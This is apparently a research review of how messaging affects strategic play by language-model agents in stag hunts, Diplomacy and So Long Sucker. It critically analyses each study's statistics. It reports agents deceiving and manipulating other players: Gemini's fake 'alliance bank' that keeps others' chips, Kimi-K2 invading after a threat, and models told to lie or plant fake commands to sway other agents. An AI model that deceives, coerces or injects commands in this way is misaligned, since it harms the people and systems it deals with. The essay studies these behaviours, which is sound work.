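People announced the risky option about equally often in both games. But when both players had announced it, more than 96% of choices in the ordinary game followed the announcement, compared with less than 50% in Aumann's variant. Contrary to Aumann's prediction, talk still helped a little in the variant, but it also led to more mismatched choices than silence did.

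Repeated play can make a promise to cooperate self-committing, even in a prisoner's dilemma. Farrell and Rabin discuss two firms that agree to limit their output as long as neither cheats. If they care enough about future profits, each has a reason to keep the agreement while the other does. But the proposal is usually not self-signalling, because a firm that plans to cheat immediately would also like its rival to cut output.

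Whether one or both players can send messages also matters. If Susan and Roberto want to eat together but prefer different restaurants, each may announce a favourite, which leaves the choice unsettled. Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment on a similar game in which one-way messages coordinated people much better than two-way messages. Clark and colleagues cite earlier research that found the opposite in the ordinary stag hunt, perhaps because both players there need reassurance. Letting only one agent send messages in a benchmark may therefore improve coordination in one game and do little in another.

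### Zero-sum games and the third player

In a two-player zero-sum game, messages cannot help either player against an opponent that plays well. In Calhamer's example of the two fleets, Turkey gains a centre half the time when both players choose at random. If Turkey first announces where it will attack, Italy can ignore the announcement and still choose at random. Turkey can do the same with anything Italy writes, so talk does not change the average result.

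This argument applies to every finite two-player zero-sum game, because any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other. The receiver can ignore a message that would help the sender, and the sender can withhold information that would help the receiver.

In a three-player game, two players can share an interest even when the payoffs add up to zero. Suppose Players 1 and 2 can take either a northern or a southern territory from Player 3, but only if they both attack the same one. If they succeed, each gains 1 and Player 3 loses 2. If they attack different territories, nothing changes.

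Players 1 and 2 now have the same problem as the two colleagues choosing a restaurant. They succeed half the time if they guess at random, but they can succeed every time if one of them sends the message "I will attack in the north". This message is both self-committing and self-signalling. It would have to be private if Player 3 could move its defenders in response.

The players must also find a partner, as in the three-player majority game, where any two can share a prize at the third's expense. Two players who attack together may stop sharing an interest once the attack is over. If only one of them can keep the captured territory, the promise "you can have it afterwards" is not self-committing, although a binding offer would solve that problem. In a competitive game with several players, an agent may therefore have good reason to believe a rival's message about this turn but doubt one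 about the next.

### Language models in a stag hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested a stag hunt with four language-model agents. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. If anyone hunted hare, the stag hunters got nothing and each hare hunter got 3. In one version, each agent could broadcast one word to the others before everyone chose.

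An agent should hunt stag if it thinks the chance that all three others will do so is greater than 0.3, since 10 × 0.3 equals the 3 points it would get for certain by hunting hare. If it thinks the others act independently and are equally likely to cooperate, the chance that each cooperates must be above about 0.67, because 0.67³ is about 0.3. An agent that puts each chance at 0.6 should therefore hunt hare, even though it thinks each of the others will probably cooperate.

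| | Hunted stag without messages | Hunted stag with messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Four different models** | 0% | 96.7% |
| **Two pairs from the same model families** | 52.2% | 100% |

The four models in the mixed groups (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) soon settled on the obvious word, "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well. This fits Farrell and Rabin's view that players begin with the ordinary meaning of a message.

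The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the two versions also differed in their instructions. Only agents with the channel were told that their goal was to send a message that would help them coordinate with the others. Some of the increase may therefore come from the suggestion to coordinate rather than from the messages. To test this, a control group could receive the same suggestion without the channel.

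The game also suits cheap talk particularly well. A hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by luring them after the stag. Madmoun and Lahlou did not test a version with Aumann's payoffs, in which a hare hunter would gain by falsely announcing "stag".

They did test messages in a game where players could gain by cheating. Each of four players received 20 tokens per round and could put some of them into a common pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. A contributor therefore got back only 0.4 of each token it put in. Players could then spend tokens to punish each other, and each token spent took three from the target.

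With messages, the contribution rate rose from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Higher contributions alone would have raised the average payoff, so the loss must have come from punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents signalling cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Communication would have looked successful if only cooperative moves had been counted.

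They also report that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview went from no cooperation without messages to full cooperation with them. This check used the contribution game with a multiplier of 4, so a contributor gets back every token it puts in. A model therefore loses nothing by cooperating, before any punishment, and the result does not show that these models would trust a promise when a broken one could hurt them.

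### Messages that make play steadier

Messages can also affect language models in ways that have little to do with how credible the promises are. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In one group, the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before each round and were told to treat each other's statements cautiously.

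Lorè and Heydari measured how far the average cooperation rate in each round strayed from a smooth curve. For Qwen 2.5 7B with neutral instructions, the typical deviation fell from 0.37 without messages to 0.06 with them. It also fell for most combinations of model and context. Individual agents could still be erratic, however, since the average would stay at 50% if half the agents cooperated, half defected, and all of them switched every round.

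In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) therefore counted how often each agent changed its move from one round to the next. They used the same four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in four games and six contexts, such as business or international relations. Agents changed their move in 63.8% of transitions without messages and 18.9% with them. Changes were significantly less frequent with messages in 71 of the 96 comparisons and significantly more frequent in five.

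Without messages, Qwen switched actions in 94.4% of transitions and Granite 3.3 8B in 91.7%, often with both players moving back and forth together. They did this even in Harmony, a game in which one action is better whatever the other player does. An agent that maximised its payoff would choose that action every time and would have no use for a message, yet messages reduced switching in Harmony by 43.5 percentage points.

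The effect was weakest in the stag hunt, where messages significantly reduced switching in 14 of 24 comparisons, compared with 21 of 24 in the prisoner's dilemma. A theory based on credible promises would not predict this for a single round. Repetition may partly explain it, because a promise can become credible over several rounds. The stag hunt also used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so a player who does not cooperate gets 3 points if the other cooperates and only 1 if not. This creates the temptation to lie that Aumann described.

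Play with messages was steadier and also better on average. Across the four games, both players chose the cooperative action 26 to 30 percentage points more often than without messages, and each agent earned 0.4 to 1.0 more points per round.

The content of the messages mattered. In the prisoner's dilemma, Lorè and colleagues found a pattern in the internal activity of Qwen and Falcon 3 7B that distinguished messages about mutual benefit from messages about putting oneself first. When they removed this pattern each time the agent chose a move, the agent switched moves more often. How a message affected the steadiness of an agent's play also depended on what the partner had just done.

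These results come from small models whose play was erratic to begin with. A model that already plays consistently has less room to improve, and it is unclear whether messages would affect it in the same way.

### From belief to action

In the theory, a message changes what the receiver believes, and the receiver then chooses the best move given that belief. A language model can fail at either step. If an agent hunts hare after three others have written "stag", it may have doubted them, or it may have believed them and chosen badly.

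*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied how three open-weight models turn beliefs into actions: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the main test, an agent repeatedly played a game with two possible actions against an opponent that chose between them with fixed probabilities. The agent saw the payoffs and the opponent's past moves but not those probabilities.

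Sobotka and colleagues trained a simple statistical program, called a probe, to estimate the opponent's strategy from the model's internal activity just before it chose a move. They treated this estimate as the model's internal belief, and also asked the model to predict what the opponent would do. In most tests, the internal beliefs were more accurate than the stated predictions.

The models made poor use of this information. In about 95% of games, a model would have earned more by choosing the best response to its internal belief than it did with its own play. Llama closed only 34.4% of the gap between choosing at random and playing perfectly. Acting on its internal beliefs would have closed nearly all of the rest. Llama would also have played better by acting on its stated beliefs.

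One reason was that the model favored the label "A". It often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when that action was labeled "A", but a much lower probability when it was labeled "B". Writing the internal belief into the prompt partly corrected this bias and strongly affected the model's choices, but it did not consistently raise payoffs. A true and useful message may therefore change an agent's move without improving it.

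The probe detects information present in the model, which may be more than the model can use. Its result is therefore limited evidence about belief in the ordinary sense, but the finding for stated beliefs does not depend on the probe. With GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

In long games, the models' internal beliefs responded less and less to new evidence, and the models retained the opponent's first and most recent moves better than those in between. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating early, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end. An agent that judges promises by its partner's record would be vulnerable to the same tactic.

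### Receivers that trust too much

Cheap-talk theory assumes that receivers know the sender's motives and discount its messages accordingly, but people often do not behave this way. Lorè and Heydari cite several studies, including Cai and Wang (2006), which found that human senders reveal more than the theory predicts. They also cite experiments in which receivers trusted messages too much despite knowing the sender's incentives, and others in which receivers trusted them too little.

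In the example of the request for troops, a receiver that believed every figure would give the sender exactly what it wanted, *t* + *b*, and would itself lose *b*². With a bias of 0.1, that loss is only 0.01, less than the 0.031 it loses when the two players can exchange only "low" and "high". With a bias of 0.4, the loss is 0.16, about twice what it would lose by ignoring the messages. Believing every figure is worse than ignoring the messages only when the bias exceeds about 0.29.

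The argument about zero-sum games is also weaker when the receiver is too trusting. If Italy believes Turkey's announcement and covers the wrong centre, Turkey gains a centre every time instead of half the time. A two-player zero-sum game with chat can therefore still be a useful test, because any advantage one agent gains by talking reveals a weakness in the other.

O'Neill and colleagues, who built C2C, suggest that language models may be especially sensitive to messages because their training to be helpful assistants conflicts with the aim of winning. In their games, the language-model agents closed 67.6% of their deals without a counter-offer, compared with 56.3% for people, a difference just short of statistical significance. Gemini 3.1 Pro closed 79.8% of its deals this way, significantly above the human rate.

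Accepting an offer quickly is weak evidence of trust, since an agent may agree to a deal that it plans to break. Researchers could test trust more directly by asking each agent, before it moves, how likely its partner is to keep the deal, and comparing the answers with how often partners keep their deals.

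## The same game played with and without talk

If agents accept most of the deals they are offered, a message channel should affect the outcomes of their games. The most direct test is to play the same game with and without the channel. Researchers have done this in Diplomacy, C2C and So Long Sucker, a 1950 four-player game of alliances and betrayal.

### Three comparisons

People who ask whether talk helps may have any of three experiments in mind:

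- Silence everyone, and compare the results with games in which everyone can talk. This measures what the channel does to the game.
- Silence one player while the others keep talking. This measures what the channel is worth to that player.
- Let everyone talk, but make one player better or worse at it. This measures what skill in talking is worth.

The answers can be very different. Suppose that in a three-player game, any two players who attack together gain 1 point each and the third loses 2. Players can coordinate only by talking, and when all three can talk, every pair is equally likely to form.

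| Who can talk | Average result of a player who can talk | Average result of a player who can't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 |
| Two players | +1 | −2 |
| All three | 0 | – |

When all three players can talk, each is in the winning pair two times out of three, so its average result is (2/3 × 1) − (1/3 × 2) = 0, which is no better than when nobody can talk. But a player who is cut off while the other two can still talk loses 2 points in every game.

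In a four-player game that treats all players alike and always has exactly one winner, the average win rate is 25%, whether or not the players can talk. Letting everyone talk can still change which models win, how long the games last and what happens in them.

This limit does not apply to games with joint gains, such as the stag hunt, where messages can improve everyone's result. It also does not apply when a researcher measures only one seat. If the same model always plays France in Diplomacy, a message channel can raise or lower its average score, because the other six powers lose or gain the difference.

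### o3 and Kimi-K2 in Diplomacy

Duffy and colleagues had each model they ranked play 20 games of press Diplomacy as France. Devstral-Small, a small model, played the other six powers, and no game went beyond the game year 1925.

France's score is the sum of the years it lasted, the supply centres it held at the end and, if it won, the years left to play. The published scores are consistent with counting years from 1900, so a France that lasts until 1925 and holds 16 centres scores 41, and one that wins with 18 centres in 1920 scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48. OpenAI's o3 came first of 12 models with an average of 41.2, just ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 with 40.6.

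The agents keep ratings of one another, and the other powers rated the two leaders very differently. They rated o3 favorably even when it had a large army, and Kimi-K2 much lower. Duffy and colleagues suggested that good relations might hold a player back by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, o3 should pull further ahead of Kimi-K2 when the agents cannot send messages. They repeated the test without messages, and o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew.

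| | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **With messages** | 0.65 points | 0.79 |
| **Without messages** | 3.1 points | 0.021 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a lead at least this large, in either direction, if the two models were equally good. At the usual 0.05 threshold, o3's lead is statistically significant without messages but not with them.

This does not show that messages changed the lead, because the change of 2.45 points could easily be due to chance. The p-values imply a standard error of about 2.4 points for the lead with messages and 1.3 for the lead without them, which gives about 2.8 for the change. If messages had no effect, a change of 2.45 points or more would still occur nearly four times in ten. The data are compatible with no effect and also with a large one.

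Even if the change is real, it may have nothing to do with friendship. In one of Duffy and colleagues' case studies, Kimi-K2, playing France against Devstral-Small, told Italy in autumn 1906 to pull its armies back from Tyrolia and Venice or face an attack. Italy complied, and France invaded it anyway in spring 1908. Kimi-K2 can't make such threats without messages, so the larger gap could mean that it played worse rather than that o3 played better.

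The agents' own ratings also fit poorly with the friendship hypothesis. In all models except Claude Opus 4, an agent that gained more supply centres rated the other powers as more hostile, although the other powers' ratings of that agent stayed closer to neutral.

In another game, talking helped o3, playing Russia, to conquer Kimi-K2's Turkey. o3 demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Turkey could have defended the city but gave it up, and Russia moved on Ankara as well. By autumn 1905 Turkey had lost its last centre. Shortly before, it had agreed to disband a fleet in exchange for an "honourable exit" and had passed on information about Italy's plans. This is a single game, but it shows that o3 sometimes kept attacking after an agreement.

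To test the hypothesis properly, a researcher could find positions where o3 can take a centre from a power it rates as an ally, then replay each one with that rating changed to "Neutral". Duffy and colleagues' program can already replay a single turn many times, and they use this feature in a separate experiment on methods of persuasion.

### Negotiation and o1's losses

An earlier experiment showed a larger effect in fewer games. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divided the seven powers of Diplomacy among two to five agents. It describes two experiments for each arrangement, one with negotiation and one without, which suggests that each experiment was a single game.

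OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, stood out. In a preliminary test against six passive powers, with no negotiation, o1 won in 10 game years and GPT-4o in 16. Most of the other models had not won after 20. The table shows how many supply centres three of the models held at the end of the main games, first without negotiation and then with it.

| Number of agents | o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
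|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 27 → 15 | 22 → 18 | 16 → 15 |
| **3** | 20 → 10 | 15 → 18 | 6 → 13 |
| **4** | 17 → 10 | 15 → 17 | 7 → 8 |
| **5** | 15 → 4 | 1 → 6 | 0 → 1 |

o1 had between 7 and 12 fewer centres with negotiation than without it every time. Yao and colleagues also tested o1-preview, an early version of the same model, with four agents, and its count fell from 15 centres to 11 when negotiation was allowed. The two older models gained centres with negotiation in three cases out of four.

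Yao and colleagues conclude that intense social interaction can disrupt the planning of an otherwise capable model, but the records of o1's orders don't fit this conclusion well. If negotiation had disrupted o1's planning, more of its orders should have failed. Instead, in games with four agents, the success rate of its moves rose from 70% to 85% when it could negotiate, and the success rate of its attacks rose from 44% to 83%.

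However, o1 attacked far less often. Its attacks fell from 64 to 12, and from 40% to 16% of all its moves. The share also fell with three and five agents, but stayed at 19% with two. A player with a smaller army gives fewer orders of every kind, so the drop in attacks could be either a cause or a result of o1 losing ground.

o1's messages suggest restraint. In a separate game among six models, it wrote about nine messages that promoted peace for every one that provoked conflict, the highest ratio of any model. The other players also accepted 67% of its proposals, a higher share than for any other model. An agent can evidently be very good at getting agreement and still lose territory, perhaps because it agrees to leave its neighbours alone. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about as many hostile messages as peaceful ones, and held 16 centres with or without negotiation. Duffy and colleagues' idea about friendship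 would fit o1 better than o3.

The changes could also be regression to the mean. When each condition consists of one game, the model that did best in silence was probably somewhat lucky and will tend to do worse the next time under any rules, while weak models will tend to do better. The table roughly fits this pattern. However, o1 did worse with negotiation in all four arrangements, which would happen by chance only one time in sixteen if negotiation made no difference.

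The two-agent game is also odd because GPT-4o controlled four powers and o1 the other three, so almost everything one agent gained, the other lost. A good player can safely ignore messages in such a game. If o1's drop from 27 centres to 15 was not just bad luck, o1 either believed messages it should have ignored or played worse because it had more to read and write.

### So Long Sucker

Four game theorists, including John Nash, designed So Long Sucker in 1950. Each of the four players starts with chips of its own colour. Players take turns adding chips to piles, and a player whose chip matches the one directly beneath it captures the pile. A player who runs out of chips has to get one from another player or drop out. Players therefore need allies, but no alliance can last to the end because the last player left wins.

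Apart Research's *Deception Scales*, a self-published web summary, covers 146 games that Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B played in January 2026. Each player has three chips in the short version, which takes about 17 turns, and seven in the long version, which takes about 55. Players could chat in some games but not in others.

| Share of games won | Short, silent | Short, talking | Long, silent | Long, talking |
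|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 9.3% | 34.9% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| **GPT-OSS 120B** | 67.4% | 32.6% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| **Kimi K2** | 4.7% | 16.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| **Qwen3 32B** | 18.6% | 16.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first write-up of these games, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026), opens by reporting that as the game gets more complex, Gemini rises from 9% to 90% and GPT-OSS falls from 67% to 10%. It attributes this reversal to manipulation, which it says builds up over a long game. But the 9% comes from short games without chat and the 90% from long games with chat. *Deception Scales* even plots the 9% in a chart labelled "Talking Mode".

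Gemini rose from 9.3% to 70.0% without chat and from 34.9% to 90.0% with it. Most of its rise therefore occurred in games without chat. Gemini may have deceived the others through its moves, or it may have planned better over 55 turns than over 17.

The percentages also imply that there were few games. All eight figures for the short version fit 43 games per column. Gemini's 9.3%, for example, is 4 wins out of 43. The figures for the long version fit 10 games per column, and those for a medium version with five chips fit 20. Two sets of 43, 20 and 10 games add up to 146, the stated total.

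On these counts, the best evidence that talk changed who won comes from the short games. With talk, Gemini's wins rose from 4 to 15 and GPT-OSS's fell from 29 to 14. If talk made no difference, results this far apart across the four models would occur in only about one in 400 experiments. In the long games, Gemini went from 7 wins in 10 games to 9 in 10, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time. The write-up bases its conclusions about talk on the long games, where the evidence of an effect is weaker.

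It is unclear how talk made GPT-OSS lose its lead in the short games. The other three may have agreed to gang up on the strongest player, or the extra text may have distracted it. GPT-OSS was itself the most active talker. Over all the games, it wrote 62% of the messages and made 156 of the 228 alliance proposals that *Deception Scales* counts.

### The alliance bank

In the talking games, Gemini would offer to hold another player's chips for safekeeping, then call the arrangement an "alliance bank" and promise to return the chips once the board was clear. Finally, it would announce that the bank had closed, in one game just before it won.

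Gemini mentioned the bank 23 times in games against the other models. The write-up does not compare games with and without the bank, so its effect on Gemini's wins is unknown. The bank cannot have contributed to Gemini's 70% win rate in the long silent games. A later article on the same games nevertheless mentions the 70% and the fake institutions in the same sentence.

Four copies of Gemini also played 16 games against each other. They talked 377 times about "rotation", a scheme for taking turns fairly, and never mentioned a bank. The write-up infers that Gemini cooperates with players it expects to reciprocate and exploits those it finds weak.

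That is one possible reading. But Sinishaw and colleagues found that copies of one model tend to make the same choice when they have the same information, so four copies could easily settle on the same scheme without judging each other's strength. Their win rates of about 25% each are little evidence for either reading, because identical players will win equally often over enough games however they treat each other. A researcher could test the two readings by having Gemini play three copies of another model that is just as strong.

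### Playing against people

The later article, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026), shares its main title with the first write-up but adds games against people. Between 19 January and 19 February 2026, members of the public could play So Long Sucker online against three language-model agents. They finished 605 games and won 535, or 88.4%. The three agents won the other 70, an average of about 4% of games each, compared with the 25% expected if all four players were equally matched.

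The article concludes that AI deception works on other AI systems but not yet on humans. These games can't establish that, because the opponents varied but chat was always allowed. People won 88% of the games, and if they would have won as many without chat, the agents' messages neither helped nor hurt. The games barely tested the bank, since the agents mentioned it only seven times.

A simpler explanation, suggested by the article's figures, is that the agents wore each other down and the person had to beat whoever was left. When an agent captured a pile and chose whose chip to destroy, it picked another agent 86% of the time. Two of its three opponents were agents, so it would have picked an agent about 67% of the time if it had targeted all three equally.

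The sample has several weaknesses:

- Volunteers opened 6,047 sessions and finished only a tenth of them. The article argues that people did not quit because they were losing, since the person had already been knocked out in only 20 of about 2,900 abandoned games. But in 98% of those games nobody had been knocked out yet, and a player can be well behind before that happens.
- The article speaks of 605 human players, but it counts games. It also reports win rates by experience, so some people probably played more than once.
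- The mix of agents varied. People won 92.8% of 207 games against three copies of Kimi K2, but only three out of five against a team of Gemini, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. Five games are too few to support the article's claim that mixed teams are harder to beat.
- The stated total of 698 games does not match 146 games among models plus 605 with people.

About 500 of the people used the chat, so in roughly 100 games the human player seems to have stayed silent while the agents could still write. Comparing the two groups would give only a rough first estimate of how much using the chat helps a player, because people who choose to talk may also be better or more motivated players.

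### Cicero

The argument that planning matters more than talk predates all of these experiments and grew out of Cicero, a Diplomacy program that Meta presented in *Science* in 2022. Cicero combined a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, with a separate planning program. It chose its moves first and then wrote messages to fit them. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

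Newspapers praised Cicero's skill at negotiation, and the journal's editor described it as having mastered Diplomacy. But a program that plans and negotiates well can win because of either skill. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two.

They first had seven copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games. In every game, three copies chosen at random could exchange messages and the other four could not. The quality of the messages varied from game to game, with 60 games for each of three levels:

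1. The three copies wrote to each other in ordinary English, as Cicero normally does.
2. Only messages about moves got through. A separate program recognised these by translating each sentence into a formal notation for its meaning.
3. The program replaced each message with one from an old human game. It came from the same year and the same pair of powers, but usually had nothing to do with the position.

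The best level, which passed on only messages about moves, brought a copy of Cicero just 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France, by contrast, brought 2.8 more centres than playing as Russia, the power in the middle of the range. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that tactics drive Cicero's performance.

The comparison is with irrelevant messages, so it tests how good the messages were rather than the effect of silence. The design also limited how much talk could help. Each talking copy could reach only two of its six opponents, and those two might be on the far side of the map. All seven copies planned in the same way, so they could probably predict each other fairly well without talking. France's advantage is also a high standard to compare against, since a gain of 0.9 centres, which the interval does not rule out, would be nearly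 a fifth of an average player's share of the 34.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Copies of Cicero won 20 of the games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good.

Before each round of talks, the human players entered the orders they planned to give. The researchers also recorded Cicero's plans. They could therefore count a suggestion as persuasive if the receiver followed it but had not already planned to. They counted a commitment as broken if a player said it would make a move and then did not.

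| Sender and receiver | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **Human to human** | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| **Human to Cicero** | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| **Cicero to human** | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| **Cicero to Cicero** | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People persuaded each other about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them, and they broke their word more often than Cicero did. The figures for commitments are rough because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, compared with about four in five for persuasion.

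Cicero won most of its games even though it was less persuasive than average, which is the best evidence for the view that it relied on planning. However, two features of the experiment may have understated its persuasiveness. The experiment did not count a suggestion as a success if the receiver already planned to do the same thing, even if the advice was excellent. The human players also knew they were playing against a machine, unlike those in the 2022 league. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, even though Cicero broke its word less often. Some of them may have rejected good proposals because they came from Cicero.

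People also lied more often to Cicero than to each other. They labelled about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 messages), compared with about 2% of their messages to other people (45 messages). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people thought Cicero would not hold a grudge.

Later work has mostly built on the reassessment. When Duffy and colleagues introduced their program in 2025, they read the reassessment as suggesting that special training in communication may matter less than researchers had thought. Cicero's planning program was much stronger than its language model, so it was natural to ask which of them accounted for its results. The question is different for a present-day agent, in which one language model reads the board, writes the messages and chooses the orders. Changing how such an agent talks also changes the text from which it plans.

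Neither part of the reassessment shows how Cicero would have done if it alone had been unable to talk. It could always send messages in the games with people, and in the games among copies, half of a silent copy's opponents were also silent. A silent power might be an obvious target for human players who can talk, since it can't offer alliances or answer accusations. If so, Cicero may have needed to talk only well enough to keep people from targeting it.

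### What the results support together

Letting all players send messages can change which model wins. Only the short games of So Long Sucker provide enough data to show this, and those results are self-published and nobody has replicated them yet. The two Diplomacy experiments also suggest this effect but are too small to confirm it.

Whether talk helps or hurts seems to depend on the model. Gemini 3 Flash won more often with talk and GPT-OSS won less often, and talk may have held back o1. A ranking from silent games may therefore not hold in games with messages, even when the rules are otherwise the same. The stronger claim that talk rewards the best deceiver has less support, because Gemini already dominated the long silent games and o1 lost ground while the others accepted most of its proposals.

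Planning is still the most likely reason for Cicero's wins and for Gemini's rise in long silent games. But that doesn't make talk less important, because a good plan in Diplomacy often needs another player's support, and only an agent that can plan can work out what to ask for.

Larger samples would settle some of these questions. A good chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 90% in long games of So Long Sucker would require about 60 games with chat and 60 without, six times as many as in January 2026. Detecting a change of 2.45 points in o3's lead would require about ten times as many games as Duffy and colleagues played. Their 20 games with o3 cost about $250 at 2025 prices, so 200 games would cost around $2,500 for each condition.

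No researcher in these experiments silenced one language-model agent while all its rivals kept talking. That comparison matters most to a single player, and more games of the same kind would not provide it. In the three-player example, the channel was worth 2 points in that comparison, although giving it to everyone made no difference on average.

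## Persuasion between agents

Silencing one player would show how much the channel helps that player, but not how the player's messages influence opponents. A message can change an opponent's orders through a good argument, a lie, a threat or an offer, and a win rate doesn't show which of these had the effect.

### Four ways to move an army

Suppose that in Diplomacy, Austria has an army in Serbia. Turkey has an army next door in Bulgaria and wants the Austrian army to leave. Russia has an army in Galicia, next to Budapest, which Austria has left empty. Turkey could try any of the following:

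- **Persuasion** changes what another player believes or prefers by argument, information or framing. Turkey points out that Russia can walk into Budapest and that the army in Serbia is close enough to defend it.
- **Deception** causes another player to hold a belief that the deceiver takes to be false, in order to gain by it. Turkey claims that Russia has announced an attack on Budapest, although Russia has told Turkey nothing.
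- **Coercion** attaches a cost to refusing. Turkey says that it will side with Russia for the rest of the game unless the army leaves.
- **Bargaining** changes the offer. Turkey promises to support the army's move from Serbia to Rumania.

Persuasion and deception change how Austria sees the options it already has. Coercion and bargaining add a penalty or a reward that depends on what Austria does. No rule in Diplomacy enforces either, so they work only if Austria believes that Turkey will follow through. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) attributes to Schelling the argument that a threat is credible only if the sender can communicate its resolve and limit its own later options, however strong its military is.

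### Borderline cases

Suppose that in a game of Diplomacy, Turkey truthfully warns Austria that Budapest is in danger, but doesn't mention that it plans to take Serbia once Austria's army has left. If Austria concludes only that Budapest is in danger, Turkey has persuaded it, though for selfish reasons. If Turkey also expects Austria to conclude that Serbia will be safe, it is deceiving Austria, even though the warning is true. The message is the same in both cases, so a researcher would need evidence of what Turkey expected, such as its private reasoning, to tell them apart.

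**A threat the speaker would carry out anyway.** Turkey may say that it will attack Serbia if Austria's army stays there, when attacking would be its best move in that case even if it had said nothing. This is closer to a warning than to coercion, because Turkey is only telling Austria about a consequence that already exists. But if Turkey would attack whether or not the army leaves, it is deceiving Austria, since the threat implies that leaving will prevent the attack.

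This makes it hard to classify an ultimatum from Duffy and colleagues' case study. Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy and then invaded although Italy had complied. With the threat, France had also offered to redirect one of its armies to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Its private diary at the time of the invasion described moving the army in Tuscany to Rome. If France had planned the invasion from the start, the offer was deceptive. If it changed its mind later, it made the threat and the offer in good faith and then broke the agreement.

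**Insincere apologies.** An apology for an earlier attack can lead the other player to expect better behaviour or lose interest in revenge, even though it gives no information about the board and makes no offer. An agent that apologises while planning to attack again is deceiving its target. It is harder to judge an agent that has no such plan but apologises only because apologies tend to work. Its regret may be false, but the target may still be right about what it will do next. It is unclear what sincere regret would mean for a language model, so the agent's later moves are a more useful test of the apology than its tone.

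### Six strategies in one position

Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion directly by replaying a single moment of a Diplomacy game:

1. They set up a position in spring 1920 in which every other power rated Turkey as an enemy. The sample prompt in their appendix, which names France instead of Turkey, describes a power with four supply centres and four units.
2. They told the model playing Turkey to improve these ratings and which strategy to use. It had to write privately to some or all of the others, and could also use the public channel. The prompt warned that the others would expect manipulation.
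3. Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, played all the other powers. After one phase of negotiation, each power updated its rating of Turkey.
4. The researchers counted any shift away from "Enemy" as a success and recorded its size.

The experiment tested six strategies in 20 trials each and was repeated with different models playing Turkey. Five were reason, a sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy and an appeal to fairness. The sixth, planting a fake command in the message, succeeded 31% of the time but did not rely on persuasion.

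Lying succeeded 11% of the time. Lying and apologising both worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy and fairness, which rarely succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models, while GPT-4.1-mini produced no significant shifts with any of the five ordinary strategies.

Duffy and colleagues describe no trials in which Turkey stayed silent, so some powers might have softened their ratings even without a message from it. But if ratings often improved on their own, they should also have improved when Turkey appealed to reason or fairness. They rarely did, so such changes probably explain little of the result, unless those appeals made the other powers more hostile.

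It is less clear why lying worked. A model that is free to lie can invent an attack by a third power or promise a supply centre it intends to keep. Mistral-Small may have responded to such a promise because it was generous, in which case an honest promise of the same centre might have worked just as well. The apology is also hard to interpret, because the sample prompt describes a power that the others have been trying to destroy all game and mentions nothing that power has done wrong.

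The experiment has two larger limits. Every target was the same small model, Mistral-Small in 2025, so the ranking of strategies may not apply to other agents. The experiment also measured success by changes in the target's ratings of other powers rather than by its moves. If a power changes its rating of Turkey from "Enemy" to "Unfriendly", that counts as a success even if it attacks Turkey on the same turn. The ratings do appear in the text from which a model writes its orders, so they may influence play, but Duffy and colleagues did not report whether the orders changed.

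Persuasion methods that work on one target can fail on another. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with human persuaders. The human persuaders could persuade a program that chose rationally, but o3 could not. Both could persuade human targets, using messages that would not have worked on the program.

People and o3 also appealed less often to what the target knew or wanted when the target was a human instead of a program. People made 6.1 such appeals per game with the program and 1.3 in a later experiment with human targets, while o3 made 4.7 and 0.6. The researchers conclude that o3 supplied information without first working out what the target lacked. A high success rate against an easy target is therefore weak evidence that an agent can fit an argument to a particular opponent.

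### Which tactics go with success

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) looked at moves as well as words. They analysed 4,000 games between people on the website webDiplomacy, choosing games that included several experienced players.

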